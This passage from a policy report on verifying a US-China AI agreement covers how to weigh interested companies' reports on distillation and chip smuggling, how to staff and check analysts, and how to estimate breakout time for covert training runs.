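On 9 September the Chinese Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on them (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). It argued mainly that distillation is a neutral technique that American companies use too. That is true of distillation in general, but it doesn't rebut the allegation about fraudulent accounts. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen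 and Zhang, 2026), Tian Feng said Anthropic aimed to hold back Chinese AI. Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, so his view also comes from inside the industry.

### Nvidia and the scale of chip smuggling

Model developers have mostly had a commercial interest in reporting misconduct. In the smuggling dispute, however, Nvidia had an interest in playing it down, because evidence of large-scale smuggling strengthens the case for further restrictions and for tracking chips after sale. The company took a $4.5 billion charge in early 2025 after the US government restricted sales of its H20 chip to China.

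On 30 April 2025 Anthropic argued for tighter controls and mentioned smugglers who had hidden chips in fake pregnancy bumps and among live lobsters. Nvidia dismissed these stories as "tall tales". Customs officers had made both kinds of seizure, but they had found ordinary processors and a few dozen graphics cards, which shows little about the smuggling of AI servers. In May Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion. CNAS and Epoch AI estimate that more than 100,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled in 2024 alone.

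Huang's statement was weak evidence even if he believed it. Nvidia often doesn't know who ends up with its chips, so smuggling could easily have been common without Nvidia having any evidence of it. In December 2025, after press reports that DeepSeek was using smuggled Blackwell chips, Nvidia called the alleged scheme far-fetched but said it pursued every tip.

Nvidia's count of the chips at Megaspeed's sites is much more useful. It left about 50,000 imported chips unaccounted for, which was awkward for Nvidia, so an analyst has little reason to suspect the company of inventing the shortfall.

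### The 2015 agreement on commercial hacking

Companies have judged compliance with an agreement between Washington and Beijing before. On 25 September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets and give its companies a commercial advantage. The agreement still allowed spying for national security. An analyst looking for violations therefore had to establish who the hackers were, what they wanted and whether their government knew.

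On 19 October the American security company CrowdStrike said it had detected hackers affiliated with the Chinese government breaking into seven American companies, five in technology and two in pharmaceuticals. The first intrusion came the day after the agreement was announced. CrowdStrike's software had blocked the intrusions before the hackers could take anything, so the company inferred a commercial motive from the choice of targets. FireEye, a competitor, said that Chinese groups were still active but that it was too early to conclude they were spying for commercial gain.

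FireEye published a longer record in June 2016. It had counted 262 network compromises since early 2013 by 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for the Chinese state. The monthly number fell from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016. The fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, so compliance could not have started it. FireEye suggested other causes, including a reorganisation of the Chinese military and American indictments of Chinese officers. Some groups kept attacking companies after the agreement.

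Later official assessments were harsher. In March 2018 the US Trade Representative concluded that China was still using hacking to steal commercial secrets. That November Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement. Lohn recalls the optimism of 2015 and says he now hears less of it.

CrowdStrike and FireEye could both have been right, because seven intrusions in under four weeks are compatible with a large fall over three years. FireEye could count only the intrusions it detected, so its numbers would have dropped if Chinese hackers had become either fewer or more careful. Both companies sold protection against hackers, so evidence of a continuing threat was good advertising for CrowdStrike, while FireEye was telling customers that one of the main reasons to buy its products had shrunk. FireEye's finding therefore deserved somewhat more trust,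 though its count could not show what Beijing had ordered or known.

### What an interested report is worth

Suppose an AI company would report a violation by a rival 90% of the time when there is one and 30% of the time when there is none. Its report has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.30 = 3. In the example case, an analyst who was sure that the building holds an AI cluster put the probability of a violation at about 10%. If the company reports that the building's operator broke the limit, the odds of a violation rise from 1:9 to 3:9, and the probability rises to about 25%.

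A company that would lose from a finding of a violation is a different kind of source. Suppose a chip maker would report a violation only 20% of the time when there is one, and 1% of the time when there is none.

| Source | Likelihood ratio of a report | 10% becomes | Likelihood ratio of no report | 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm that gains from a finding | 3 | 25% | 0.14 | 2% |
| Firm that loses from a finding | 20 | 69% | 0.81 | 8% |

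A report of a violation is far stronger evidence when it comes from a chip maker that is reluctant to report one than from a developer that is eager to. The chip maker's denial is very weak evidence that no violation occurred. The developer's silence is useful evidence of compliance, because it would normally have spoken up if it had found anything.

A developer's failure to confirm a claim about a rival is evidence against the claim only if the developer has investigated and is free to speak. When Brockman declined to confirm the claim about Kimi K3 in July, an analyst might have lowered the probability that Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. But OpenAI accused Moonshot two months later. It may still have been investigating in July, or its lawyers may have advised Brockman to say nothing.

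### When several reports have one origin

Two independent reports, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, multiply the odds by 9 and raise a probability of 10% to 50%. A third would raise it to 75%. But if all three companies drew on the same data, the probability should be 25%, the same as after one report. Circular reporting occurs when a claim comes back through another channel and looks like independent confirmation.

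The case against DeepSeek contains a likely example. Mahmood says that independent reporting has corroborated the claim that DeepSeek distilled OpenAI's models, citing two articles from 29 January 2025. The *Wall Street Journal* article reports that OpenAI was investigating DeepSeek, which is OpenAI's own suspicion. The *Fortune* article reports a remark by the White House's AI adviser, which may also repeat OpenAI's suspicion unless the adviser had evidence from another source.

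American companies are also becoming less independent of one another as sources. Fudan University relays a Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information about distillation through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. This makes sense as a defence, since a laboratory banned by one company can move to another. But if one company wrongly links an internet address to DeepSeek and passes it to the other two, all three will attribute any traffic from that address in their own logs to DeepSeek because of one company's mistake.

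The September advisory describes prompts that ask a model to narrate the reasoning behind a finished answer, and its description closely matches one that Anthropic had published in February. The agencies may have confirmed the practice with their own intelligence, or they may have relied mainly on what companies gave them. In the second case, anyone who cites both the advisory and Anthropic's posts is counting the same logs twice.

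The claim can also spread through foreign governments. The State Department asked its diplomats to raise distillation with them, according to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*. An ally that later warned Washington about DeepSeek might only be repeating what an American diplomat had told it. To avoid mistaking such a warning for independent confirmation, an agency should record where each claim first came from and count original sources instead of reports.

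### Questions to put to the source

If a developer tells the agency that a party trained a model above 10^26 FLOP in the flagged building, the agency should first ask how the developer could know. A former employee of the site might have seen the machines. But if the developer inferred the run from how good the party's latest model is, it has no special access, and the agency's own analysts can make the same inference using a current estimate of how much compute that performance requires. Anthropic, for example, could count the exchanges on its own service, but it could only infer what MiniMax did with them.

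The agency should ask a company for the raw logs behind its claims about a rival. Companies have decent reasons not to publish logs, which contain customers' information and would teach violators how to avoid detection, but they can still show them to a government analyst in confidence. The analyst can then check how the company attributed the traffic and whether it counted ordinary customers among the suspects. Anthropic said that one network of more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts had mixed distillation with unrelated requests. If a company refuses even a confidential inspection, the analyst should give its claims a lower likelihood ratio.

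Analysts can also learn from which laboratories a company does not accuse. If a developer accused every Chinese laboratory, its accusations would provide no information about any one of them. ByteDance reportedly banned its researchers from distilling rival models in 2023, and Anthropic had not accused it by August 2026 (Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). This suggests that Anthropic's method can distinguish between laboratories, although this is a single case and the ban is only reported.

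Past accuracy is the best guide to the 90% and the 30%, but an agency will rarely learn whether an old accusation was true. It can still score a company on details that later became public, such as chip counts, release dates and the names of people whom prosecutors eventually charged. Statements against a company's own interest, like Nvidia's count at Megaspeed, deserve extra weight. Companies know this, so an analyst should check that a concession actually goes against the company's interests. A developer's admission that its defences failed, for example, may look candid but also supports its request for government help.

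### Rejecting a true report

An analyst who distrusts interested sources can easily discount them too much. A likelihood ratio of 3 is modest, but treating it as 1 means ignoring the evidence entirely. If other evidence has already brought the probability of a violation to 30%, a report from the eager developer should raise it to 56%. A government that accuses when the probability exceeds 50% would then accuse. If it ignored the report because the developer stood to profit, it would leave the case open and might miss a violation.

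In early 2025 OpenAI had an obvious motive to say that DeepSeek's cheap and impressive model depended on OpenAI's work. But a year later Toner found the evidence of distillation strong, so anyone who rejected the claim because of that motive was probably wrong about whether distillation took place. Sceptics had a better case for doubting how much it contributed, which is still unclear. Similarly, CrowdStrike's report of seven intrusions was good advertising, but it was also early evidence of what American officials concluded in 2018.

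A firm's motive should affect only the two percentages in the calculation, mainly the chance that it would report a violation when there is none. The analyst should write both down next to the firm's name. A colleague who thinks 30% is too low for the chance of a false report can then propose 50%, which would lower the ratio from 3 to 1.8 and the probability of a violation at the flagged building from 25% to 17%.

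## Finding analysts who understand the technology, and checking their work

A colleague can challenge an analyst's percentage only if they know enough about the subject to propose a better one. In the example case, someone has to know how developers run large training jobs to judge whether 40% utilisation is plausible. Judging compliance also requires knowledge of chips and electrical power, the party's language and institutions, and what the agreement counts as one training run.

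People usually learn AI engineering, arms control and Chinese affairs in separate careers. An engineer who has kept 10,000 chips running has had little reason to read arms control treaties, and most China specialists have never trained a model. Analysts also need security clearances, which can rule out good candidates. Mahmood told Congress in April 2026 that about 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions earned their undergraduate degrees in China, and cited this as an espionage risk. But these researchers are also the most likely to combine experience of large-scale training with fluent Chinese.

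### Staff, budgets and pay

IFP reports that barely 50 people in the world work on technical methods of AI verification, even by some optimistic counts. If the United States and China made a deal before those methods were ready, IFP expects that intelligence agencies would have to do much of the work of certifying compliance. The agencies do not publish how many AI specialists they employ, but IFP recommends that they hire private-sector specialists on contract, which suggests that it thinks they have too few.

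The American government's main group of AI specialists works at the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which until recently was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In April it had 20 to 30 full-time employees, which Mahmood said limited its capacity to answer requests from intelligence agencies. Two government documents alone had given it at least 21 separate tasks.

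The centre has since become less stable. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior officials out of the centre, at least a tenth of the staff Mahmood counted. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) said the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

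The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, is partly responsible for tracking chips. Congress's auditor, GAO, found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan, although its funded positions had risen from 403 in fiscal 2013 to 585 in fiscal 2024. Most of the posts it has requested since are for investigators. For fiscal 2026, it requested 226 positions for enforcement and 19 for specialised engineers (*BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission*, 2025). Its fiscal 2027 request included 38 such engineers, who would also serve as technical witnesses in criminal cases (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027*). BIS requested $450 million in total for fiscal 2027, compared with the $235 million enacted for 2026 (Torres, *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*, 2026).

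| Body | Staff | Yearly budget |
|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | 20 to 30 (April 2026) | $10 million (November 2026) |
| BIS | 585 funded positions (fiscal 2024) | $235 million (fiscal 2026) |
| UK AI Security Institute | more than 100 technical staff (2025) | about $80 million (November 2026) |
| Proposed by IFP for the American centre | 184 | at least $84 million |

BIS has also lost people. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* reports staff turnover of nearly 20% and a fall of about 25% in licences processed. In October 2025, layoffs at the Commerce Department reached BIS and the standards institute that houses CAISI, before a judge temporarily blocked them. Axios' *Trump firings could derail AI action plan* (2025) reports fears that the department would lose institutional knowledge. If an analyst left, the department would lose their knowledge of why an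 earlier assessment assumed one chip rather than another.

Pay is an obvious obstacle to replacing them. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026) gives the 2025 salary limit as $195,200 for almost all technical posts and $250,600 for the most senior officials. Median pay for software engineers at AI companies exceeds $500,000. The British institute advertised research posts in 2025 at up to £145,000, which is no better than the American limit. Even so, an American scheme that offers technologists one or two years in government drew more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month, though it is unclear how many of those people could assess a training run.

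### When only one person in the room knows

An agency with a single AI specialist will tend to accept whatever the specialist says. In the example case, the estimated chance that a run using the whole building exceeded the limit could range from 4% to 35%, depending only on the specialist's guess at utilisation. Colleagues who have never trained a model have no grounds for preferring one guess to another. If five of them sign the report along with the specialist, a minister may think that six analysts reached the same judgement independently, when five of them relied on the specialist's guess.

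Agencies that hire a contractor to do the calculation have a similar problem. A contractor who used the wrong parameter count for DeepSeek-V3 would be off by a factor of 18, and the spreadsheet would still look professional. An agency with no specialist can at least ask for estimates of several runs of known size before the contractor sees the published figures. That would catch large errors, but not an assumption that holds for published runs and fails for secret ones.

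Specialists from American laboratories may expect other developers to work as their old employers did, using the newest chips, one large site and the same number format. A laboratory short of good chips has more reason to try other methods, as DeepSeek did with V3. This mirror-imaging can lead an analyst to miss a violation by dismissing a site as too poorly equipped for a large training run, or to suspect one wrongly by mistaking unfamiliar equipment for a disguise.

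Adding more people from the same few laboratories helps less than it appears to. If the errors of any two analysts have a correlation of r, the average of n analysts is only as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.6, ten analysts are worth 1.6 independent analysts, and fifty are still worth only 1.6. Four analysts whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 are worth 2.5. So an agency would do better to put a laboratory engineer with a power engineer, a China specialist and a treaty lawyer than to hire ten engineers who used to work together. AI tools can translate documents and check arithmetic for such a team, but someone still has to know when their answers are wrong.

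### Hiring from AI companies

The people who know most about large training runs work for AI companies or have recently left them. Mahmood testified that most of the American centre's staff are engineers and machine-learning experts with experience at AI companies, universities or startups. Without such people, an agency could hardly question what the companies tell it.

But a former employee may own shares in a company that would gain from a finding against a foreign rival, may hope to work there again, or may trust old colleagues. American officials generally have to sell most of their shares in private technology companies, a rule that Mahmood lists among the reasons experts stay away. Mahmood also proposes a reserve of specialists who would work for the government for up to 130 days a year and keep their private jobs. They would bring current knowledge, which becomes outdated quickly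 in this field, but they would have a conflict of interest for the whole appointment. Reservists could reasonably teach analysts how training works and test their calculations, but they shouldn't decide whether their employer's competitor broke an agreement.

Much looser ties can also raise suspicion. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes an adviser to President Biden who used a little-known law to hire staff, who then pushed for policies that Anthropic supported. The adviser and the staff had ties to a nonprofit funded by a major investor in Anthropic, which some people called a conflict of interest.

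The government can also lose an expert because of where they used to work. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, briefly became director of the American centre. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote that the administration ousted Burns after four days and that many people blamed its hostility to Anthropic. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* also attributes the removal to his ties to Anthropic. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports only that the department chose someone else, Chris Fall, while Burns was still going through the hiring process. Fall resigned in July.

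The centre's staff now report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute its findings, while others hope that the centre will gain prominence and money. The critics have the stronger argument when it comes to compliance judgments, because a White House that has just signed an agreement, or wants to leave one, has a preferred answer. An agency can limit both kinds of pressure by listing each specialist's past employers and shareholdings alongside the judgment, using specialists from competing companies, and finalising the probability before anyone outside the team sees it.

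### Which checks have worked in experiments

Intelligence agencies have long taught structured techniques meant to protect analysts from their own biases. The best known is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. The analyst draws a table with the possible explanations along the top and the evidence down the side, marks where each piece of evidence conflicts with an explanation, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it.

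For the flagged building, the table would correctly show that a warm roof fits every explanation. But ACH has no obvious place for a starting probability. Almost no evidence would conflict with the explanation that a violation is well hidden, so an analyst who only counted conflicts could rank that explanation first, however rare such violations are.

David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami tested ACH on 50 intelligence analysts in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (2018). The analysts had to judge which of four invented tribes a person belonged to, given each tribe's size and how common certain features were among its members. One group used ACH, which it had just learned, and the other used any method it liked. The ACH group was better at judging which information was useful, but the other group's probabilities were slightly more accurate.

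Two simple statistical corrections helped far more. The researchers first adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, then averaged them across analysts. Together, these corrections cut the average error by 61%. Suppose an analyst gives the flagged building a 60% chance of being a cryptocurrency mine, a 50% chance of being a permitted AI site and a 20% chance of hiding a violation. These add up to 130%, so the simplest correction is to divide each by 1.3, which gives 46%, 38% and 15%.

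Later studies also found little support for ACH. Dhami, Ian Belton and Mandel reported in 2019 that analysts trained in the technique skipped some of its steps, and found mixed evidence that it reduced confirmation bias. In 2020 Karvetski, Mandel and Daniel Irwin compared ACH with a method that led people through Bayes's rule one step at a time. Neither method improved accuracy or helped people deal with correlated evidence. Following a procedure is therefore probably not enough to stop an analyst from counting correlated readings from two heat sensors as two separate confirmations.

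Training in probability has a better record. In a 2015 experiment, Mandel gave 43 intelligence analysts brief instruction in how to lay out probability problems. Afterwards, their answers were more consistent with one another and closer to what Bayes's rule gives. The test came immediately after the lesson, so it doesn't show how long the benefit lasts.

Stronger evidence comes from forecasting tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored for four years from 2011. Researchers assigned some volunteers to a short course that taught them, among other things, to look for comparable past cases. The trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6 to 11% better than the untrained forecasters'. In its simplest form, this score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, so a 10% forecast scores 0.01 if the event does not happen and 0.81 if it does. The improvement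 is modest, but the course took less than an hour.

Working analysts can also be quite accurate without any special technique. In a 2014 study, Mandel and Alan Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian strategic intelligence reports. The analysts were very good at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not, and senior analysts did better than junior ones. Their main fault was underconfidence, especially on harder questions. But they saw how their forecasts turned out, while an analyst who clears a building may never learn whether it held a violation.

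These experiments provide little evidence about problems without base rates. The 2018 experiment gave participants the base rates, and most tournament questions had some precedent. In 2008, Paul Lehner and colleagues tested ACH without base rates by asking 24 people to explain a real explosion aboard the battleship USS Iowa. ACH reduced confirmation bias only among participants without experience in intelligence analysis, and the experiment didn't measure whether anyone reached the right answer. None of this work tested accuracy on a case like the flagged building, which has no past violations to compare it with.

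IFP proposes a contest that could provide some cases with known answers. Teams would run real AI work on small clusters under mock agreements, and win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that another team had cheated. Analysts could judge the same clusters from outside and then learn which teams had cheated. Their scores would show who reads the evidence well and which checks help. The share of teams that cheated would be useless as a starting probability that a government is cheating, because the organisers would be paying people to cheat.

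### Writing the finding

Even a good judgment can mislead if its wording is vague. In 1951 an American intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, later asked colleagues who had agreed to the phrase what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. The 2002 estimate on Iraq expressed "high confidence" that the country was continuing its banned weapons programmes, but gave no probability.

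Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets the American standards for analysis, ties such words to numbers.

| Words | Probability |
|---|---|
| almost no chance | 1 to 5% |
| very unlikely | 5 to 20% |
| unlikely | 20 to 45% |
| roughly even chance | 45 to 55% |
| likely | 55 to 80% |
| very likely | 80 to 95% |
| almost certain | 95 to 99% |

The bands are too wide to use alone. An AI company's report with a likelihood ratio of 3 could raise the probability of a violation from 21% to 44%, and the violation would still be called "unlikely". In 2018, Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues tested the effect of such rounding on 888,328 geopolitical forecasts and found that replacing the forecasters' numbers with broad categories like these consistently made the forecasts less accurate. A finding should therefore give the number as well as the word.

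The directive distinguishes likelihood from confidence, which describes how good the evidence and reasoning are, and forbids analysts to put a probability and a confidence level in the same sentence. An analyst could put the chance of a violation at 10% with high confidence after a thorough inspection, or with low confidence after seeing one satellite picture. The directive also requires analysts to separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternatives, explain what follows if a key assumption is wrong, and, where appropriate, name the signs that would change their judgment.

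Suppose the analyst in the example case has become sure that the building holds an AI cluster, but nobody has inspected it. The finding might then look like this:

| Part of the finding | Example case |
|---|---|
| Probability | A training run above 10^26 FLOP during the 90 days is very unlikely (about 10%). |
| Confidence | Low. The type of chip, the number format and the use of the cluster are all assumptions. |
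| Leading innocent explanation | The cluster ran inference (50%). Training below the limit is next (about 40%). |
| Assumptions that carry the conclusion | Training and inference are equally likely; the chips are H100s using 16-bit numbers at 40% utilisation. |
| What would reverse it | A power meter detects training, and records show newer chips running 8-bit numbers. |

The analyst should also report how much the 10% probability changes when one assumption changes. At 20% utilisation it falls to 2%, and with 8-bit numbers it rises to 24%. The last row lists two observations because neither would be enough alone. If the meter detected training but the chips were still H100s using 16-bit numbers, the probability would be about 19%. If newer chips and 8-bit numbers together quadrupled the computing, but nobody knew whether the cluster was training, it would be about 39%. With both observations,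 it would be about 77%, assuming the size estimate could still be wrong by a factor of 4 either way.

Somebody then has to check that the report meets the standards. In a 2019 study by Alexandru Marcoci and colleagues, 15 raters used criteria from the directive to grade 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. Individual raters agreed poorly with each other, but the average grades of groups were reliable, and the researchers recommended at least three raters for each report. Reviewers without technical training can see whether a finding about the building states its assumptions, but at least one of the three has to know enough about training runs to judge whether 40% utilisation is a sensible assumption.

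## How long a violator needs: breakout time for AI

Every check on a finding takes time, because reviewers have to read it, companies have to hand over logs and inspectors have to reach the building. Whether a government can safely wait for these checks depends on the breakout time, which is how long a party needs to get a prohibited capability after deciding to violate the agreement. If the violator gets the capability before the checks are done, even a correct finding comes too late to prevent it.

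### Breakout time for a nuclear weapon

Nuclear analysts usually define breakout time more narrowly, as the time a state needs to make enough plutonium or weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. They leave out the time needed to build the bomb because outsiders can hardly see that work. A state can assemble a weapon in small laboratories, but making the material takes large plants or gives off detectable emissions (Allison and Herzog, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, 2025).

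According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, the IAEA defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material with which it cannot rule out the manufacture of a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in the process. The agency also has timeliness goals for how soon its inspectors should detect that a state has diverted material.

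| Material | Significant quantity | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Fresh highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

The IAEA's goals for detection time are longer for materials that need more work before they can go into a bomb. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that the agency assumes the state already has secret plants for shaping the material and has tested all the other parts. Detection should then take about as long as the shaping. But the agency estimates that a state could turn plutonium metal into bomb components in 7 to 10 days, well within the one-month goal.

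Breakout time became a negotiating target in the 2015 agreement with Iran. American officials estimated that Iran could make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in two or three months, and they wanted to extend that to at least a year. The time depends on how much enrichment is still needed and how fast the centrifuges can do it, so the agreement cut both the number of centrifuges and the stock of partly enriched uranium. After the United States left the agreement in 2018, Iran expanded both. In 2023 a Pentagon official put the breakout time at about 12 days.

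### What changes for AI

Governments have not agreed on an AI equivalent of 25 kg of uranium-235. The FLOP thresholds in the strictest and loosest bans that researchers have proposed differ by a factor of a thousand. Nuclear specialists also argue about whether 8 kg of plutonium is the right figure, but the physics of a chain reaction limits how far apart their estimates can be, whereas no such law connects FLOP to danger.

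The owner of a finished AI model can copy it, whereas a state with enough uranium for one bomb has to make as much again for a second. Model files can run to terabytes, but copying them is trivial for anyone with unrestricted access, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*. A two-terabyte model would take about 27 minutes to send over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. Once a copy is stored elsewhere, shutting down the data centre would not remove the capability, although the violator would still need chips to run the model. Daley argues that a system provides information but no warning if it detects a prohibited run only after someone has trained and copied the model.

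Finally, the requirement for AI falls over time, whereas a bomb will need about as much uranium in ten years as it does now.

### The violator's two clocks

The formula for the size of a training run, rearranged, gives the time a violator needs:

breakout time = required FLOP ÷ (chips × speed × utilisation)

Suppose a party hides 100,000 H100-equivalents, roughly what the AI Futures Project thinks a competent covert project could divert. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes

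10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days

| Hidden H100-equivalents | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7 hours × 10, or 2.9 days | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| 1,000,000 | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 29 days |

These are times to cross a legal limit. A violator can take longer to gain a capability that matters, because it also has to install the chips, prepare data, recover from failed runs and do post-training. It can take less time if the capability needs less computing than the limit allows.

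Suppose the capability that worries the negotiators took 10^27 FLOP when the parties signed, and the requirement falls threefold a year. For the same 100,000 chips, counting only the main training run, the two clocks compare like this:

| Years after signature | FLOP needed for the capability | Time to gain it | Time to cross a limit of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^27 | 290 days | 29 days |
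| 1 | 3.3 × 10^26 | 96 days | 29 days |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 32 days | 29 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^25 | 11 days | 29 days |

At signature, the violator crosses the limit 260 days before it has the capability, so the limit gives early warning. Two years later, the gap is three days. By the third year, a party can gain the capability without breaking the agreement.

The flagged building in the example case is much slower. With 15,400 H100s at 40% utilisation, it would need 188 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, and it has been running for 90. If it is doing one continuous training run, the chance that it has crossed the limit rises from 19% on day 90 to 50% on day 188 and 79% after a year. An analyst who gives even odds that the cluster is training should therefore raise the probability of a violation from 10% to 25% and then 39% over the same period, if the power stays steady and no other evidence appears.

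### The defender's clock

The defender has to detect the project, establish who is responsible, review the finding internally, get inspectors to the site and respond. Past cases show how long parts of this can take.

| Case | What happened in between | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, which broke a treaty on missile defence | American detection to Soviet admission | 6 years |
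| Russian missile under the INF Treaty | American accusation to American withdrawal | 5 years |
| Secret Syrian reactor | Israel's bombing of it to the IAEA's finding of non-compliance | 3 years 9 months |
| Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz | public exposure to the IAEA's finding of non-compliance | 3 years 1 month |
| North Korea, 1993 | IAEA request for a special inspection to its finding of non-compliance | 7 weeks |
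| Soviet missiles in Cuba, 1962 | first photographs to President Kennedy's announcement of a naval blockade | 8 days |

The slow cases probably overstate the time a government would need in an emergency. Officials often chose to keep negotiating, and few thought another month would be fatal. Cuba shows how fast a government can move, but it wasn't a treaty inspection. The photographs also clearly showed missile sites, and a government would find it much harder to act on a photograph of a warm roof.

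An agency can also collect information far more often than it judges compliance. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, describes an IAEA database that gathers news and other public material twice a day. The agency draws its conclusions about each state roughly once a year.

Some agreements set deadlines for access. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member that faces a challenge inspection must let inspectors inside the site's perimeter within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. No member has requested such an inspection, so nobody knows whether the inspected country would meet the deadline. The 2015 Iran agreement allowed up to 24 days to settle a dispute over access to a suspicious site.

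An AI timetable might look like this. The inspection times come from those two agreements, and the rest are invented.

| Step | Hurried government | Slow government |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 14 days | 90 days |
| Attribution | 7 days | 30 days |
| Internal review | 7 days | 60 days |
| Challenge inspection | 5 days | 24 days |
| Response | 7 days | 180 days |
| Total | 40 days | 384 days |

If a violator had 100,000 hidden chips and the limit were 10^26 FLOP, even the hurried government would respond 11 days too late. To respond in time, it would have to detect the project within three days of the start. If the limit were 10^27 FLOP, the hurried government would have 249 days to spare, but the slow one would be 95 days late. At the flagged building, where detection has already taken 90 days, the hurried government would finish its steps on day 116, before the central estimate of day 188,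 and the slow one would finish on day 384.

A fixed deadline for detecting cheating can also become too long as a pause continues. In Gan's example of a pause during which computing keeps growing, a trailing country that cheats from the first day needs 12 months to catch up with the leader. If it starts a year into the pause, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years it needs 5.7. An agency that takes ten months to detect cheating would be in time if the cheating began on the first day, but too late if it began a year later.

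### Judging earlier on weaker evidence

Suppose an agency gives a 10% chance that a party has a covert project. If the project is real, each week brings an independent piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. The agency's probability passes 50% after six weeks and 90% after eleven. If inspection and response take 12 days, a 290-day breakout leaves ample time to reach 90%. A 29-day breakout leaves 17 days, enough for two weekly reports. The government would then have to decide when the probability is only 20%.

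An agency in that position will be tempted to skip its slowest checks, such as outside reviewers and a company's raw logs. It may also treat urgency as evidence. A short breakout time makes a violation more dangerous, but it doesn't make the warm roof more likely to hide one. It can justify acting at a lower probability, depending on how much harm each kind of error would do, but the analyst should not raise the probability estimate because time is short.

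Analysts should give leaders the breakout estimate as a range. If the 29-day estimate could be wrong by a factor of 4 either way, the true figure lies between about a week and four months.

### Whether a small lead could be decisive

The harm from a late warning depends on what the violator can do with a head start. In the most alarming scenarios, AI systems do AI research and produce better AI systems, which do the research even faster. Scher and colleagues think this loop could lead within months or a couple of years to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

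Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* that a pause could make the loop much faster. Under Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposed agreement, the United States and China would pause software progress around 2030 but keep adding chips. Davidson calculates that computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase speeds up the loop about fivefold. If the agreement then collapsed, progress that would have taken a year might take two weeks in 2033 or less than a day in 2040. A single secret project could gain a decisive advantage before anyone responded.

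The AI Futures Project expects covert projects to be slow because they would have so few chips. In its scenario, a covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents when the world has 200 million. Even so, *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, written by a Plan A co-author, estimates about a 20% risk that a covert project overtakes the agreement or is on track to do so. A commenter on *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions* is more sceptical and expects competition to erode a small lead, because cheap models can do much of the work of expensive ones.

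In Gan's example, a trailing country that cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause overtakes the leader after a year. But the leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. Cheating benefits the violator in this case only if it can use its temporary lead before then, perhaps in a cyberattack or a military confrontation.

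Gan considers how large a secret lead would have to be to be decisive between two equally capable countries. In his example, if six months of normal progress is enough, no agreement is worth keeping, because the burden of deterring a violation would outweigh what either side gains from the pause. If a decisive lead takes 12 months of progress, the agreement can last about a year, and if it takes 18 months, nearly two years. Gan chose the payoffs behind these results for illustration, but the results show how much the life of an agreement depends on the size of a decisive lead, which nobody can yet judge from experience.

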